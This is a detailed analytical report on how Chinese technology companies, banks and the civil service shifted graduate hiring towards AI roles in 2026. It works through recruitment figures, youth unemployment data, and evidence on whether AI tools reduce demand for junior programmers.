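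China Daily reported in May 2025 that Baidu had also promised 21,000 internships over three years, an average of 7,000 a year. The 2026 summer drive alone would fall short of that average unless Baidu took on many more than 5,000 people, but it could make up the difference with internships at other times of the year.

More internships do not necessarily mean more graduate jobs. Baidu said it wanted to hire a larger share of its interns full-time. Suppose a company needs 3,000 graduates and hires 2,000 of them from its interns, up from 1,000. It can then cut its autumn vacancies from 2,000 to 1,000 and still hire 3,000 people.

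Ant Group's figures for March 2026 put AI technical roles at about 60% of the total but do not separate internships from full-time jobs. CnTechPost gave no comparable figure for spring 2025, so the 2026 figures don't show whether Ant added jobs or changed the mix.

### Full-time jobs

In August 2025, Alibaba advertised 7,000 full-time openings for the class of 2026, and over 60% were focused on AI, TechNode reported. The share was close to 80% at Alibaba Cloud, Amap and the workplace app DingTalk. Across the whole company, it reached 80% in August 2026, in the drive for the class of 2027. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴2027届应届生招聘启动 涵盖8大职类 AI相关岗位占比80%* (2026) gives the number of recruiting units and job categories in that drive, but not the number of vacancies.

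ByteDance offered more than 5,000 full-time positions in 2025, up at least 25% from 4,000 the year before. Research and development hiring rose by 23%, about the same pace as the total. The growth included both AI jobs, in algorithm roles, and conventional software jobs, for front-end and client-side developers, who build the parts of websites and apps that people use directly.

ByteDance's figures for 2026 are less informative because 陈 reported growth in product and algorithm jobs but no total. Overall hiring could still have fallen. If product jobs had been 10% of all openings, for example, their 20% increase would have added only 2% to the total, and a small cut elsewhere could have cancelled it out.

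Baidu last published a total in September 2024, when it was looking for more than 3,000 graduates, with technical staff in most demand (TechNode, 2024). Jiang and Feng reported that in June 2025, openings in AIDU, Baidu's special talent programme, were up by 60%. Baidu did not disclose the number of openings, so the percentage is weak evidence of how its graduate hiring changed as a whole.

Baidu's 74 listings for the class of 2027 don't show how many people it plans to hire either. They would average about 40 vacancies each if Baidu were still hiring 3,000 people, but a much smaller or larger total is also plausible.

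The table shows the available figures. A dash means that the source gives no number.

| Company | Type | Date | Total places | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Internships | February 2025 | Over 3,000 | Nearly 50% | Bo |
| Alibaba | Internships | March 2026 | – | Over 80% | CnTechPost |
| Alibaba | Full-time | August 2025 | 7,000 | Over 60% | TechNode |
| Alibaba | Full-time | August 2026 | – | 80% | Eastmoney |
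| Baidu | Internships | March 2025 | Over 3,000 | 87% | China Daily |
| Baidu | Internships | March 2026 | Over 5,000 | Over 90% | Internet Info Agency |
| Baidu | Full-time | September 2024 | Over 3,000 | – | TechNode |
| Baidu | Full-time | July 2026 | – | Over 90% | People's Daily |
| ByteDance | Full-time | 2024 | 4,000 | – | TechNode |
| ByteDance | Full-time | August 2025 | Over 5,000 | – | TechNode |
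| ByteDance | Full-time | August 2026 | – | – | 陈 |

The missing totals for 2026 may be a weak sign that full-time hiring did not grow much. Baidu publicised the record size of its internship drive and would have had the same reason to publicise a record number of graduate jobs. But companies may also withhold totals because they have not settled them or do not want competitors to know their plans.

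The press still described the 2026 drives as an expansion. 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) wrote that the big companies were greatly increasing their AI jobs, and the clearest number it gave was a rise of more than 50% in Xiaomi's demand for AI-related positions. That is evidence of more AI jobs at Xiaomi, but not of more jobs overall. For example, if AI jobs had been 40% of Xiaomi's openings, a 50% increase in them would have raised the total by 20%, but only with all other openings kept.

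### How many other jobs could remain at Alibaba?

If exactly 60% of Alibaba's 7,000 openings for 2025 were AI-related, 4,200 were in AI and 2,800 were not. If the total stayed the same and the AI share rose to 80%, there would be 1,400 non-AI openings, half as many as before.

For all 2,800 jobs to remain and make up 20% of the total, Alibaba would have to double its graduate recruitment in a year, to 14,000.

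The AI share could also have risen without any new AI jobs. If Alibaba kept its 4,200 AI openings and cut the others to 1,050, the total would fall by a quarter to 5,250 and the AI share would still be 80%.

| Scenario | Total openings | AI-related | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at a 60% AI share | 7,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 80% share, no new AI jobs | 5,250 | 4,200 | 1,050 |
| 80% share, same total | 7,000 | 5,600 | 1,400 |
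| 80% share, total up by 25% | 8,750 | 7,000 | 1,750 |
| 80% share, no loss of other jobs | 14,000 | 11,200 | 2,800 |

If Alibaba's total were between 5,250 and 14,000 openings, it would have more AI openings than in 2025 and fewer non-AI openings. Below 5,250, it would have fewer of both.

The 25% scenario uses ByteDance's 2025 growth as a guide to a strong year of expansion. Even then, Alibaba's non-AI openings would fall by more than a third. If Alibaba's openings instead grew by about two-thirds, as Baidu's internships did, roughly 2,300 would be non-AI, still fewer than before.

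The figures depend on how far above 60% the AI share was in 2025. If it was 65%, there were 2,450 non-AI openings, and Alibaba would need 12,250 openings in total to keep that number, still 75% more than in 2025. Alibaba therefore probably reduced the number of openings it does not label as AI, whether or not it hired more graduates overall. Some of that reduction may be relabelling, and the calculation would not work if the company counted vacancies in one year and job titles in the other.

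The AI investor Guo Tao described a similar change across the industry. He told 陈 that general software development jobs at internet companies were becoming saturated, so employers had to move their recruitment budgets towards AI, chips and other high-value fields. Moving money within a fixed budget would change the mix of jobs without adding any. If AI specialists cost more to hire, the same budget would pay for fewer people.

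### Alibaba's total workforce

Alibaba's workforce grew from 131,462 to 132,165 in the three months to 30 June 2026, an increase of 703 people, or about 0.5%, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The company was therefore growing slowly overall just before it opened recruitment for the class of 2027.

This increase is the number of people who joined minus the number who left, so it does not show how many graduates Alibaba hired or how many staff it laid off. Hiring 7,000 graduates, about 5% of the workforce, would leave the total unchanged if 7,000 other employees left over the same period.

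Sales and acquisitions of businesses complicate headcount comparisons over longer periods. When a company sells a subsidiary, the subsidiary's staff drop out of the parent's employee total even if they all keep their jobs. An acquisition adds staff to the total even if it creates no jobs. Alibaba's reorganisation in the June quarter, which combined its cloud business with the chip designer T-Head, moved people between divisions but did not in itself change the group's total.

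Alibaba's spending suggests a stronger emphasis on technology. Its product development expenses, excluding share-based pay, were 21.1 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, up 56% from a year earlier. The company attributed the increase mainly to technology infrastructure and research and development staff, but did not say how much each contributed. Staff costs can also rise because of higher pay as well as more hiring.

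### Has graduate hiring recovered?

Several years before the 2026 drives, some Chinese technology companies were cutting costs and recruiting more slowly. In the Global Times article that People's Daily republished, the technology analyst Liu Dingding called the scale and breadth of the new drives a sharp reversal from that period. But one student said the total number of positions had fallen.

Liu's claim has some support. ByteDance increased its full-time openings by at least a quarter in 2025, and Baidu increased its internships by about two-thirds in 2026. But Liu was comparing 2026 with a period of weak hiring, so companies could be recruiting far more people than they did then and still be offering fewer full-time jobs than in 2025. He also gave no totals for the class of 2027, so his description of the scale of hiring is hard to check.

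The student's claim is even harder to check, because applicants usually can't see how many people a company plans to hire for each listing. A student might also notice fewer openings in one field and conclude that hiring had fallen everywhere.

Both accounts could be partly right if they refer to different jobs. Algorithm specialists applying to ByteDance or Baidu in 2026 had good reason to think hiring was expanding. Applicants for non-AI jobs at Alibaba probably had fewer openings than the class of 2026 did, even if Alibaba's total had grown by half.

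## How widespread is the shift among Chinese employers?

Employers outside the largest technology companies are also advertising more AI jobs, but most hire only a few AI graduates each. In a 2026 survey by the recruitment platform 51job, nearly 30% of companies were recruiting AI staff on campus, and most of those wanted five people or fewer. On Maimai, AI jobs made up 37.56% of new campus postings in the first five months of 2026, compared with 80% at Alibaba.

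### Campus job postings

New campus postings on Maimai rose by 3.56% from a year earlier between January and May 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported. AI postings rose by 47.3%, and their share of the total increased from 26.41% in 2025 to 37.56%. These figures are consistent only if the 2025 share covers the same five months.

Postings without an AI label must have fallen by about 12%. The table sets the 2025 total at 100 postings:

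| | January–May 2025 | January–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 26.4 | 38.9 | +47.3% |
| Other | 73.6 | 64.7 | −12% |
| Total | 100 | 103.6 | +3.6% |

Relabelling could explain part of the fall. In the extreme case, employers kept all 73.6 other jobs but renamed 8.9 of them as AI jobs. Only 3.6 AI postings would then be new, and AI hiring would have grown by 13.5% instead of 47.3%. This would require almost a quarter of the 2026 AI postings to be renamed jobs.

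AI jobs probably make up a larger share of graduate jobs on Maimai than in the market as a whole. The figures come from Maimai's report on students at leading universities, and 76% of C9 students in AI-related subjects are active on the platform, according to 紫牛新闻's *脉脉发布最新校招数据* (2026). Maimai also sells employers a service for finding AI candidates, so it benefits from publicity about competition for them.

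AI postings were most common in the cities where the big technology companies have their headquarters. The AI share was 49.5% in Beijing, 43.1% in Hangzhou, 42.6% in Shenzhen and 39% in Shanghai. All four are above the overall figure of 37.56%, so the average for the rest of the country must be lower.

Manufacturers are hiring AI graduates too. Makers of advanced equipment and companies in "intelligent manufacturing" accounted for 21% of campus demand for AI engineers on the recruitment platform Zhaopin from January to May, according to China Daily's *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (2026). Without a figure for 2025, it is unclear how much of that demand is new.

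At job fairs in autumn 2026, recruiters for a shipbuilder that used to look for mechanical and electrical engineers said it now wants AI graduates as well, according to 央视网's *新产业催生更多新岗位* (2026). Recruiters for a company in the southern city of Haikou that uses AI to make short dramas for foreign audiences said it had added more than 100 AI-related jobs. These included software developers and people to run its social media accounts, so smaller employers also apply the AI label loosely.

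The growth in AI postings began before 2026. Average monthly AI postings on the recruitment app Boss Zhipin grew by 8.5% in 2023 and by 74.1% in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). Meanwhile, the market may have worsened for other graduates. A careers adviser at a top East China university told Caixin that overall hiring in spring 2026 was weaker than in either of the two previous years, and that humanities students from less competitive universities were finding it exceptionally hard to get a job. This is one person's view, but it is consistent with Maimai's figures, in which AI postings accounted for the whole increase.

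### How many AI graduates does each company hire?

51job published its survey of the AI job market for the class of 2027 in August 2026. According to Du, 6,352 companies and 18,792 individuals responded, but Jiemian News' *Nearly 30% of surveyed Chinese companies hiring AI graduates, 51job report says* gives a combined total of "more than 8,000" responses. Du's figures are more specific, and *一边缩招，一边抢人* (2026), by the commentary account 多鲸, gives the same number of companies.

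Nearly 30% of the companies surveyed recruit AI staff on campus, and 56.8% of those, or about 17% of all the companies surveyed, had increased their demand from the year before. Nowcoder found a much higher share in spring 2026, when 61.5% of employers said they had more headcount for AI jobs, 今日热点网 reported. Nowcoder's survey was much smaller, and it may have reached more companies that hire technical staff because the platform is best known as a site where programmers practise for interviews. Neither platform's respondents are necessarily typical of Chinese employers.

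Most companies hiring AI graduates want only a few. 多鲸 reported that 62.4% were recruiting five people or fewer and 5.9% more than 30, which leaves about 32% recruiting between six and 30. If these percentages refer to companies that recruit AI staff on campus, about 1,200 companies wanted five people or fewer and about 110 wanted more than 30.

The largest employers therefore have a big effect on the total number of jobs. If each of those 1,200 companies hired three people, they would hire about 3,600 in total, fewer than the 4,200 or more AI openings that Alibaba alone advertised for the class of 2026.

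AI application development engineers are the companies' most common need. Du said these jobs made up 53.9% of openings, while Jiemian News reported that 53.9% of companies named them. Jiemian's version is more likely to be correct, because the survey's other results on demand are also percentages of companies. Either way, many employers outside the big technology companies want graduates who can use models, and few would have the computing power to train their own.

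51job also asked companies how AI had affected the total number of graduates they hire:

| Effect on graduate hiring | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| No clear change in the total, mainly a different mix of jobs | 68.3% |
| AI replaced basic jobs and reduced hiring | 7.3% |
| AI created new jobs and increased hiring | 6.6% |

The last two groups are almost the same size, but their effects may not cancel out, because each company counts once whether it cuts 2,000 graduate jobs or adds two. The figures also reflect employers' own judgements about the effect of AI, and a company may not know whether it would have hired more people without it.

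Graduates were more likely to see a change. Du reported that 35.9% of those surveyed said AI had replaced some traditional jobs, and 30.2% said it had created more new ones. Another 26.7% thought the number of jobs had changed little but the required skills had changed.

In a separate 51job survey, 70.2% of companies planned to recruit from the class of 2027, down slightly from 71.9% for the class of 2026. About 40% were keeping the same campus headcount. 多鲸 concluded that companies were cautious about graduate hiring overall but were giving a larger share of their limited budgets to AI.

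### Graduate numbers and youth unemployment

Chinese universities and colleges expect 12.99 million graduates in 2027, according to 央视网. The big technology companies can employ only a small fraction of them. Alibaba had 7,000 openings for the class of 2026. If ten companies each hired that many 2027 graduates, they would employ about 0.5% of the class.

In October 2026, the urban unemployment rate was 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29, and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to National Bureau of Statistics figures in 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The youngest group was more than four times as likely to be unemployed as the oldest. The rate for all ages was 5.1%. It averaged 5.2% over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026),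 so the job market as a whole was fairly steady.

Youth unemployment rises each summer as graduates start looking for work. In August 2026 it reached 18.9%, matching the highest level since the National Bureau of Statistics adopted its current method (Cheng, 2026, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*). It fell to 18.0% in September. Xiao Ning, a senior official at the bureau, said that graduates were settling into jobs and that the summer increase had been smaller than in 2025 (中新网, 2026, *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据*).

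Part of the fall in the youth jobless rate from August to October is seasonal, so the October rate is best compared with October in other years. The September rate was 17.7% in 2025, according to Reuters' *China's youth jobless rate at 17.7 percent in September*, only 0.3 percentage points lower than in 2026. The August rate was 18.9% in both years.

The youth unemployment rate excludes students, so it will not cover most of the class of 2027 until summer 2027, and then only those looking for work. For now, it reflects how hard it is for earlier graduates and young people who did not go to university to find jobs.

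Growth in AI and other high-tech industries may do little to reduce youth unemployment directly. 张 (2026) wrote in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* that high-tech industries have grown quickly but create fewer jobs relative to their output than property or services. Older industries often have long supply chains with many small companies, which employ large numbers of people.

### State banks and the civil service

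Some of the largest traditional employers of graduates are cutting recruitment. The four big state banks (Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China and China Construction Bank) planned to recruit about 64,000 people on campus for 2027, according to a count by Yicai cited in 新黄河's *银行集体开启“秋招模式”，四大国有银行今年缩招7000余人* (2026). Yicai took the numbers from a website that tracks bank recruitment and described its count as incomplete.

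The national civil service examination also offers fewer places than in the two previous years. The table gives both sets of figures:

| Recruitment year | Four big state banks | National civil service |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77,600 | 39,721 |
| 2026 | 71,500 | 38,119 |
| 2027 | About 64,000 | 35,691 |
| Change since 2025 | −18% | −10% |

In their latest cut, the banks removed about 7,500 places, more than Alibaba's entire graduate recruitment for the class of 2026. A technology company would have to add thousands of jobs to make up for this, and many applicants for bank branch jobs would not qualify for an algorithm role.

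AI may be one reason for the banks' cuts. In *银行秋招“抢人大战”来了！四大行校招计划超6万，人工智能还是香饽饽* (黄, 2026), Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, attributed the cuts to technology replacing work, business pressures and a change in the skills that banks need, but did not say how much each contributed.

China Merchants Bank, which is not one of the four, estimated that AI did the equivalent of 13.88 million hours of staff work in the first half of 2026. At 40 hours a week, that is the work of about 13,300 full-time employees. Saving time doesn't necessarily reduce recruitment, though, because a bank can give its staff other work.

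The four banks' total workforce fell by about 25,000 in the same six months, to 1.53 million. The drop may overstate the long-term decline, because the midyear count depends on when new employees start. Agricultural Bank's staff numbers, for example, vary each year as employees retire and new recruits arrive, 新黄河 reported.

The banks' hiring is also shifting towards technology. ICBC's Shandong branch listed AI, big data and cybersecurity among the subjects it urgently needed, and China Construction Bank advertised specialist jobs in AI and data analysis, according to 黄. The banks still have many openings for customer managers and other traditional staff and, unlike Alibaba, have not published the share of their jobs that are in AI.

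Civil service recruitment fell by 2,428 places in 2027, but the number of places mainly for fresh graduates stayed broadly stable, 多鲸 reported. Tax offices, which account for two-thirds of all places, cut 991.

Together, the banks and the civil service offer about 10,000 fewer places than a year earlier, which is less than 0.1% of the number of 2027 graduates. The cuts matter to people who want those jobs but are far too small to explain the youth unemployment rate.

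### Has AI reduced opportunities for young workers?

Research on Chinese job advertisements gives some evidence that AI is changing who gets hired, but does not establish how many young people have lost opportunities because of it. Much of this research compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI can do the tasks involved. A highly exposed job is not necessarily an AI-related position, since translators, for example, are highly exposed even if their work has nothing to do with building AI.

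*人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告* (2025), by a Peking University and Zhaopin team including 张丹丹, 于航 and 李泓孛, covers more than 1.62 million pairs of applicants and jobs on Zhaopin from January 2021 to July 2025. The team measured two kinds of mismatch: applicants with more education than the job required, and applicants with a degree in an unrelated subject. They counted a mismatch only when the employer replied positively, a rough sign that it might hire the applicant.

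Between 2021 and 2025, the share of employers' positive replies that went to overqualified applicants rose from 52.0% to 64.9%, and the share that went to applicants who had studied an unrelated subject rose from 40.7% to 49.3%. Applicants had not become more likely to apply for jobs that didn't match their qualifications, so the change came from employers' choices. Overqualification was especially common among people aged 16 to 24.

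The team then compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. After the release, each standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how far an occupation is from the average) was associated with an average of 11.3 extra applications per job. Employers in more exposed occupations also became less likely to reply.

But overqualification increased less in the more exposed occupations. Zhang and Li (2025) called this improvement unexpected in an English summary of *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* They suggest that employers began to describe these jobs more precisely and ask for more complex skills, which discouraged unsuitable applicants.

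The timing makes it hard to attribute these changes to AI. China ended its strict Covid controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and some occupations recovered faster than others. Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI removes changes that affected every employer equally, but not, for example, a slowdown limited to internet companies. The comparison also covers applicants of all ages and measures positive replies rather than job offers.

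The consultancy PwC looked at a longer period in *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026). It divided occupations in mainland China into four groups by AI exposure and counted online job advertisements for each. From 2018 to 2025, advertisements fell by 47% in the most exposed group and rose by 16% in the least exposed group.

The long decline in job advertisements is weaker evidence that AI has reduced hiring than it appears, because the comparison starts more than four years before ChatGPT. Advertisements in the most exposed group rose from about 4.4 million in 2024 to 4.6 million in 2025, while those in less exposed groups fell. That rise would be surprising if AI were the main cause of the long decline, because companies were using much more capable AI by then. PwC also warned that its data cover offices and other formal workplaces better than informal jobs.

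PwC's count of AI jobs is very different from the announcements by Alibaba and Baidu. Only 6.4% of job advertisements in 2025 asked for AI skills. The number of these advertisements rose by about a third from 2024, to 494,000, but was still well below the 768,000 in 2021. PwC attributed the fall in 2023 to companies cutting costs after expanding quickly.

About three-quarters of the increase in AI jobs in 2025 came from jobs that require using AI, and the rest from jobs developing it. Jobs for AI users rose by 50.8%, compared with 15.5% for developers. Across the whole economy, growth in AI jobs may therefore mainly mean that more employers expect ordinary staff to use AI tools.

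For *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), researchers at ShanghaiTech University collected 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026 and broke 1,267 occupations down into tasks. After adjusting for economic and industry cycles, they estimated a shortfall in recruitment that they attributed to AI. They argue that AI mostly splits up tasks and leads employers to combine them into different jobs, rather than eliminating whole occupations. The estimate depends on how well the adjustment separates the effect of AI from that of the economy, and job advertisements don't show who was hired.

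Youth unemployment also has causes that have little to do with AI. In *中国版「就職氷河期」への懸念* (2026), 齋藤 of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese economics institute, pointed to the gap between the jobs that increasingly educated young people want and the jobs available. Many quit soon after starting because the job doesn't suit them, and employment rules make young staff easier to lay off. Some have given up looking for work.

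### What is the government doing for the class of 2027?

The government wants to create more than 12 million urban jobs in 2026 and keep overall urban unemployment at around 5.5%, according to Xinhua. These targets cover workers of all ages. Under a five-year plan published in July, the government also aims to help 25 million unemployed urban workers find new jobs by 2030.

At a national conference in November on the class of 2027, officials promised to keep total graduate employment stable. They want state-owned companies to maintain and expand recruitment, and small and medium-sized companies to take on more graduates, 央视网 reported. They also plan extra help for universities with few links to employers, and want to pair graduates in difficulty with someone to support their job search.

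Other measures are meant to match students' skills to the available jobs. Universities and companies are to develop more "micro-majors", short sets of courses on a specialised subject. The Communist Youth League is organising job fairs, including one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where more than 230 companies in AI, chips and biomedicine offered over 4,200 jobs.

The government also pays employers to hire. A company can receive up to 1,500 yuan for each eligible graduate or other young person it hires with a contract and social insurance, according to 多鲸. Small companies may qualify for help with social insurance payments for up to a year. Another scheme refunds up to 60% of the previous year's unemployment insurance payments to small and medium-sized companies that avoid large job cuts.

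Authorities paid out 900 million yuan in hiring subsidies in the first half of 2026, enough for 600,000 people at the maximum rate of 1,500 yuan each. The subsidy is a small part of the cost of employing someone, so a company that doesn't need more staff has little reason to hire just to get it.

The hiring subsidy is also due to expire at the end of 2026, and so is a policy that lets state-owned companies temporarily expand their staff and payroll. Most of the class of 2027 will start work after that date. Officials at the November conference said they would support new measures, but employers making offers that autumn could not count on receiving the subsidy when their recruits arrived.

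## Why are the companies concentrating graduate hiring on AI?

There are four main explanations: new AI products need staff, people with the right skills are scarce, companies want to hire them before rivals do, and AI tools can now do some of the work of junior programmers. The evidence is strongest for the need to staff new products and weakest for the effect of AI tools. The most detailed study of that effect is by an American company, Anthropic, and covers only its own workforce.

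### New products need staff

A company that launches an AI product needs people to build, run and improve it. Alibaba reorganised around such products in 2026. In June, it formed a model-building unit, Token Foundry, and put chief executive Eddie Wu directly in charge (Dou, 2026, *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*). Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, linked the move to the company's search for new sources of growth. According to 陈, Alibaba's management considers building the strongest model the top priority of its AI business, which helps explain why a two-month-old unit could recruit on a large scale.

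But a new unit may not create new jobs. Alibaba built both Token Foundry and Qwen Office from existing units and products. Token Foundry took in the teams behind two models, Happy Horse and Happy Oyster, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026).

Alibaba's accounts are better evidence that its AI work is growing. The table shows Alibaba's figures for the June quarter and those for the September quarter from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Amounts are in billions of yuan, with growth from a year earlier in brackets. Profit and loss are before interest, tax and some other items.

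| | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chips: revenue | 48.4 (+45%) | 61.0 (+53%) |
| Cloud and chips: profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI models and apps: revenue | 3.3 (+16%) | 4.4 (+51%) |
| AI models and apps: loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 (+75%) | 50.5 (+60%) |

Alibaba's cloud business is growing quickly and makes a profit, so it has an immediate reason to hire. The division that develops models and the Qwen app loses more than twice its revenue. Its hiring depends on Alibaba's belief that the products will make money later.

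Alibaba's older business is growing much more slowly. Revenue from the services it sells to merchants on its Chinese shopping platforms fell by 7% in the June quarter, and would have risen by only 1% without a change in how the company accounts for subsidies. This gives Alibaba good reason to move graduate jobs from shopping to AI, even if it does not want a larger workforce.

The shopping platforms are also adding their own AI products. In May, Taobao launched a shopping assistant that helps customers from the first idea to after-sales service. For merchants, Alibaba has added agents that can list products, manage a shop, place advertisements and deal with customers. These products give Taobao and Tmall a reason to hire AI staff, but they do not prove that every graduate job labelled as AI there is an AI job.

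Capital spending is weaker evidence about jobs because it mostly pays for equipment. Alibaba has promised more than 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure, and in August 2026 it raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares, mainly for the same purpose. Some of the recent increase in spending came from higher prices for chip components, and higher prices don't require more engineers. In the June quarter, Alibaba's capital spending was more than three times its product development expenses, which include the pay of research and development staff.

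Beyond Alibaba, the spread of AI agents has created demand for people who can build them. In the three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, agent-related job postings on Zhaopin were 455% higher than a year earlier, according to the Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026). The increase followed the release of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Zhaopin did not publish the number of postings, and the large percentage may reflect a small starting number. AI engineer postings for fresh graduates rose 39.2%, 17 percentage points more than postings overall.

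The need for staff could also shrink. In November, three months after Alibaba opened its recruitment drive, Wu said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and overall investment. He blamed changes in computing-power policy around the world, including new export controls, and expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% the following year, 饶 reported. But Wu said investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so most of the class of 2027 should start work before any long-term cut takes full effect.

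### Are AI engineers scarce?

People's Daily reported that Zhaopin had 2.24 vacancies for every AI engineer looking for work in the second quarter of 2026. Demand for AI engineers had risen by 21.8% from a year earlier, while job postings across the AI industry had risen by 12.4%. The analyst Liu Dingding said companies were competing for scarce specialists by offering high salaries and shares.

A ratio of this kind divides the number of vacancies by the number of job-seekers. If Zhaopin had 22,400 vacancies for AI engineers and 10,000 people looking for those jobs, the ratio would be 2.24. The result depends on how the platform counts each side, which the article does not explain:

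- A platform could count only people who name AI engineer as their preferred job. Many software developers who could do the work would then be missing. Adding 5,000 of them to the example would lower the ratio to about 1.5.
- Employers can leave an advertisement open after filling the job, or advertise for more people than they expect to hire. Both raise the ratio.
- A vacancy for someone with five years' experience counts towards the ratio but is no use to a new graduate.

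Graduates could face strong competition even if the ratio is accurate, because of the last problem. The figure also covers only one platform, and the big technology companies recruit most students through their own websites.

The investor Guo Tao told Chen that AI staff were scarce only at some levels. He said companies lacked practical engineers who can put models to use, develop agents and use computing power efficiently. Guo gave no figures, but his view fits 51job's finding that employers most often need AI application developers.

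Guo's view is also compatible with Zhaopin's ratio, because an average can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose the 22,400 vacancies in the example include 16,000 for practical engineers, with 4,000 candidates, and 6,400 for other AI engineers, with 6,000 candidates. The first group has four vacancies per candidate and the second has barely more than one, but the overall ratio is still 2.24.

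The shortage may not last. Zhaopin described the lack of agent specialists as short-term in March, according to the Shanghai government. Engineers can move into a new field faster than universities can produce graduates in it, especially when much of the work is ordinary programming. Jobs for programmers in Java and Python, two of the most common programming languages, made up 6.7% and 6.1% of postings for agent-related work.

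Scarcity also cannot explain the high AI share on its own. Companies have trouble filling AI jobs only because they want more AI staff than they can find, and something else, such as new products, must create that demand. But a shortage of experienced engineers does give companies a reason to hire and train graduates.

### Hiring before rivals do

Guo compared the early recruitment drives to an arms race. He said AI skills take a long time to build and graduates need a year or two of training before they become core members of a team. A company that signs the best students early has more trained staff later, while its rivals have to look elsewhere.

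Because of the training period, companies are hiring for products they have not yet designed. A student who accepts an offer in August 2026 and starts in July 2027 would become a core team member between mid-2028 and mid-2029. At Alibaba, that would be around or after the end of the heaviest investment period, when Wu expects the company to start generating more cash than it spends. The student would also be in time to help meet his target of more than US$100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

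ByteDance opened its early-bird channel for AI product managers rather than for graduates in general, which is some of the clearest evidence that companies are racing to hire graduates for AI jobs. The big companies also have new competitors. One job-seeker told 陈 that the big companies were no longer necessarily the most attractive employers, now that AI start-ups and leading robotics companies were growing quickly.

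However, competition explains the timing of recruitment better than the choice of recruits. Each company has to start early if its rivals do, even if none of them needs the staff sooner. Many companies also began recruiting in August in 2025, when AI jobs made up a much smaller share of Alibaba's graduate recruitment. And a company gains from training graduates only if they stay, so those that recruit early may later have to raise pay to keep them.

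### Do AI tools reduce the need for junior programmers?

New programmers often begin with small, well-defined tasks such as writing routine code and fixing bugs. AI agents can now do much of this work, so a company whose senior engineers use them may want fewer junior programmers. The AI share of its graduate jobs would then rise even if it added no AI jobs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examined how the company's use of AI had affected its work and hiring. It drew on employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys, interviewers' notes on candidates and 17 in-depth interviews with employees, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

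Between early 2025 and 2026, the share of junior staff fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% among all its technical employees. Some managers also reported in April 2026 that AI had led them to recruit fewer people: roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software.

Other results support the view that AI caused some of the change. Junior staff numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. The team also compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, and found that adopters began submitting significantly more code. Code written by agents was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed within 90 days.

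These results are limited because engineers who choose to adopt a tool early may differ from those who wait, and more code is not necessarily more useful work. Anthropic also sells the tools. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, as the company was preparing to list on the stock market, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

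Anthropic may employ more juniors than before, even though their share has fallen. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of its workforce. If these changes cover roughly the same period, every 100 technical employees became about 275, and the number of juniors among them rose from 21 to about 39.

Evidence from Anthropic applies only indirectly to Alibaba or Baidu, partly because Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, its interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic was also growing very quickly, while Alibaba's workforce was barely growing. A fast-growing company may prefer experienced people who need little training, whether or not it uses AI.

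Anthropic's study compares junior with senior staff, while the Chinese companies' AI shares compare fields of work among people who are nearly all beginners. If Alibaba reacted to AI as Anthropic did, the most direct result would be fewer graduate jobs and more jobs for experienced staff. AI jobs would not necessarily make up a larger share of the remaining graduate jobs.

There is little direct evidence from China. Alibaba and Baidu do not appear to have published a comparable study. Guo did not blame AI tools for the saturation he saw in general software jobs, and slower growth in older internet businesses could also explain it. In 51job's survey, only 7.3% of companies said that AI had replaced basic jobs and reduced their graduate hiring. The survey covered many kinds of employer, so the proportion could be higher among software companies.

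Several Alibaba units now let candidates use AI tools in part of the written recruitment test, which suggests that they expect new programmers to work with these tools. The change doesn't show whether the units need fewer programmers as a result.

### How the explanations fit together

Companies expanding their AI businesses with new products need more engineers but find too few with practical experience, so they compete to recruit students early and train them. If demand for AI products fell, both the shortage and the early recruitment would probably ease.

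AI tools could add to the effect by reducing the number of ordinary software jobs and freeing money for AI specialists. Alibaba probably cut the number of graduate openings it does not label as AI. But it could have made the same cut by moving a limited budget to faster-growing businesses, so the cut is not evidence for one cause over the other.

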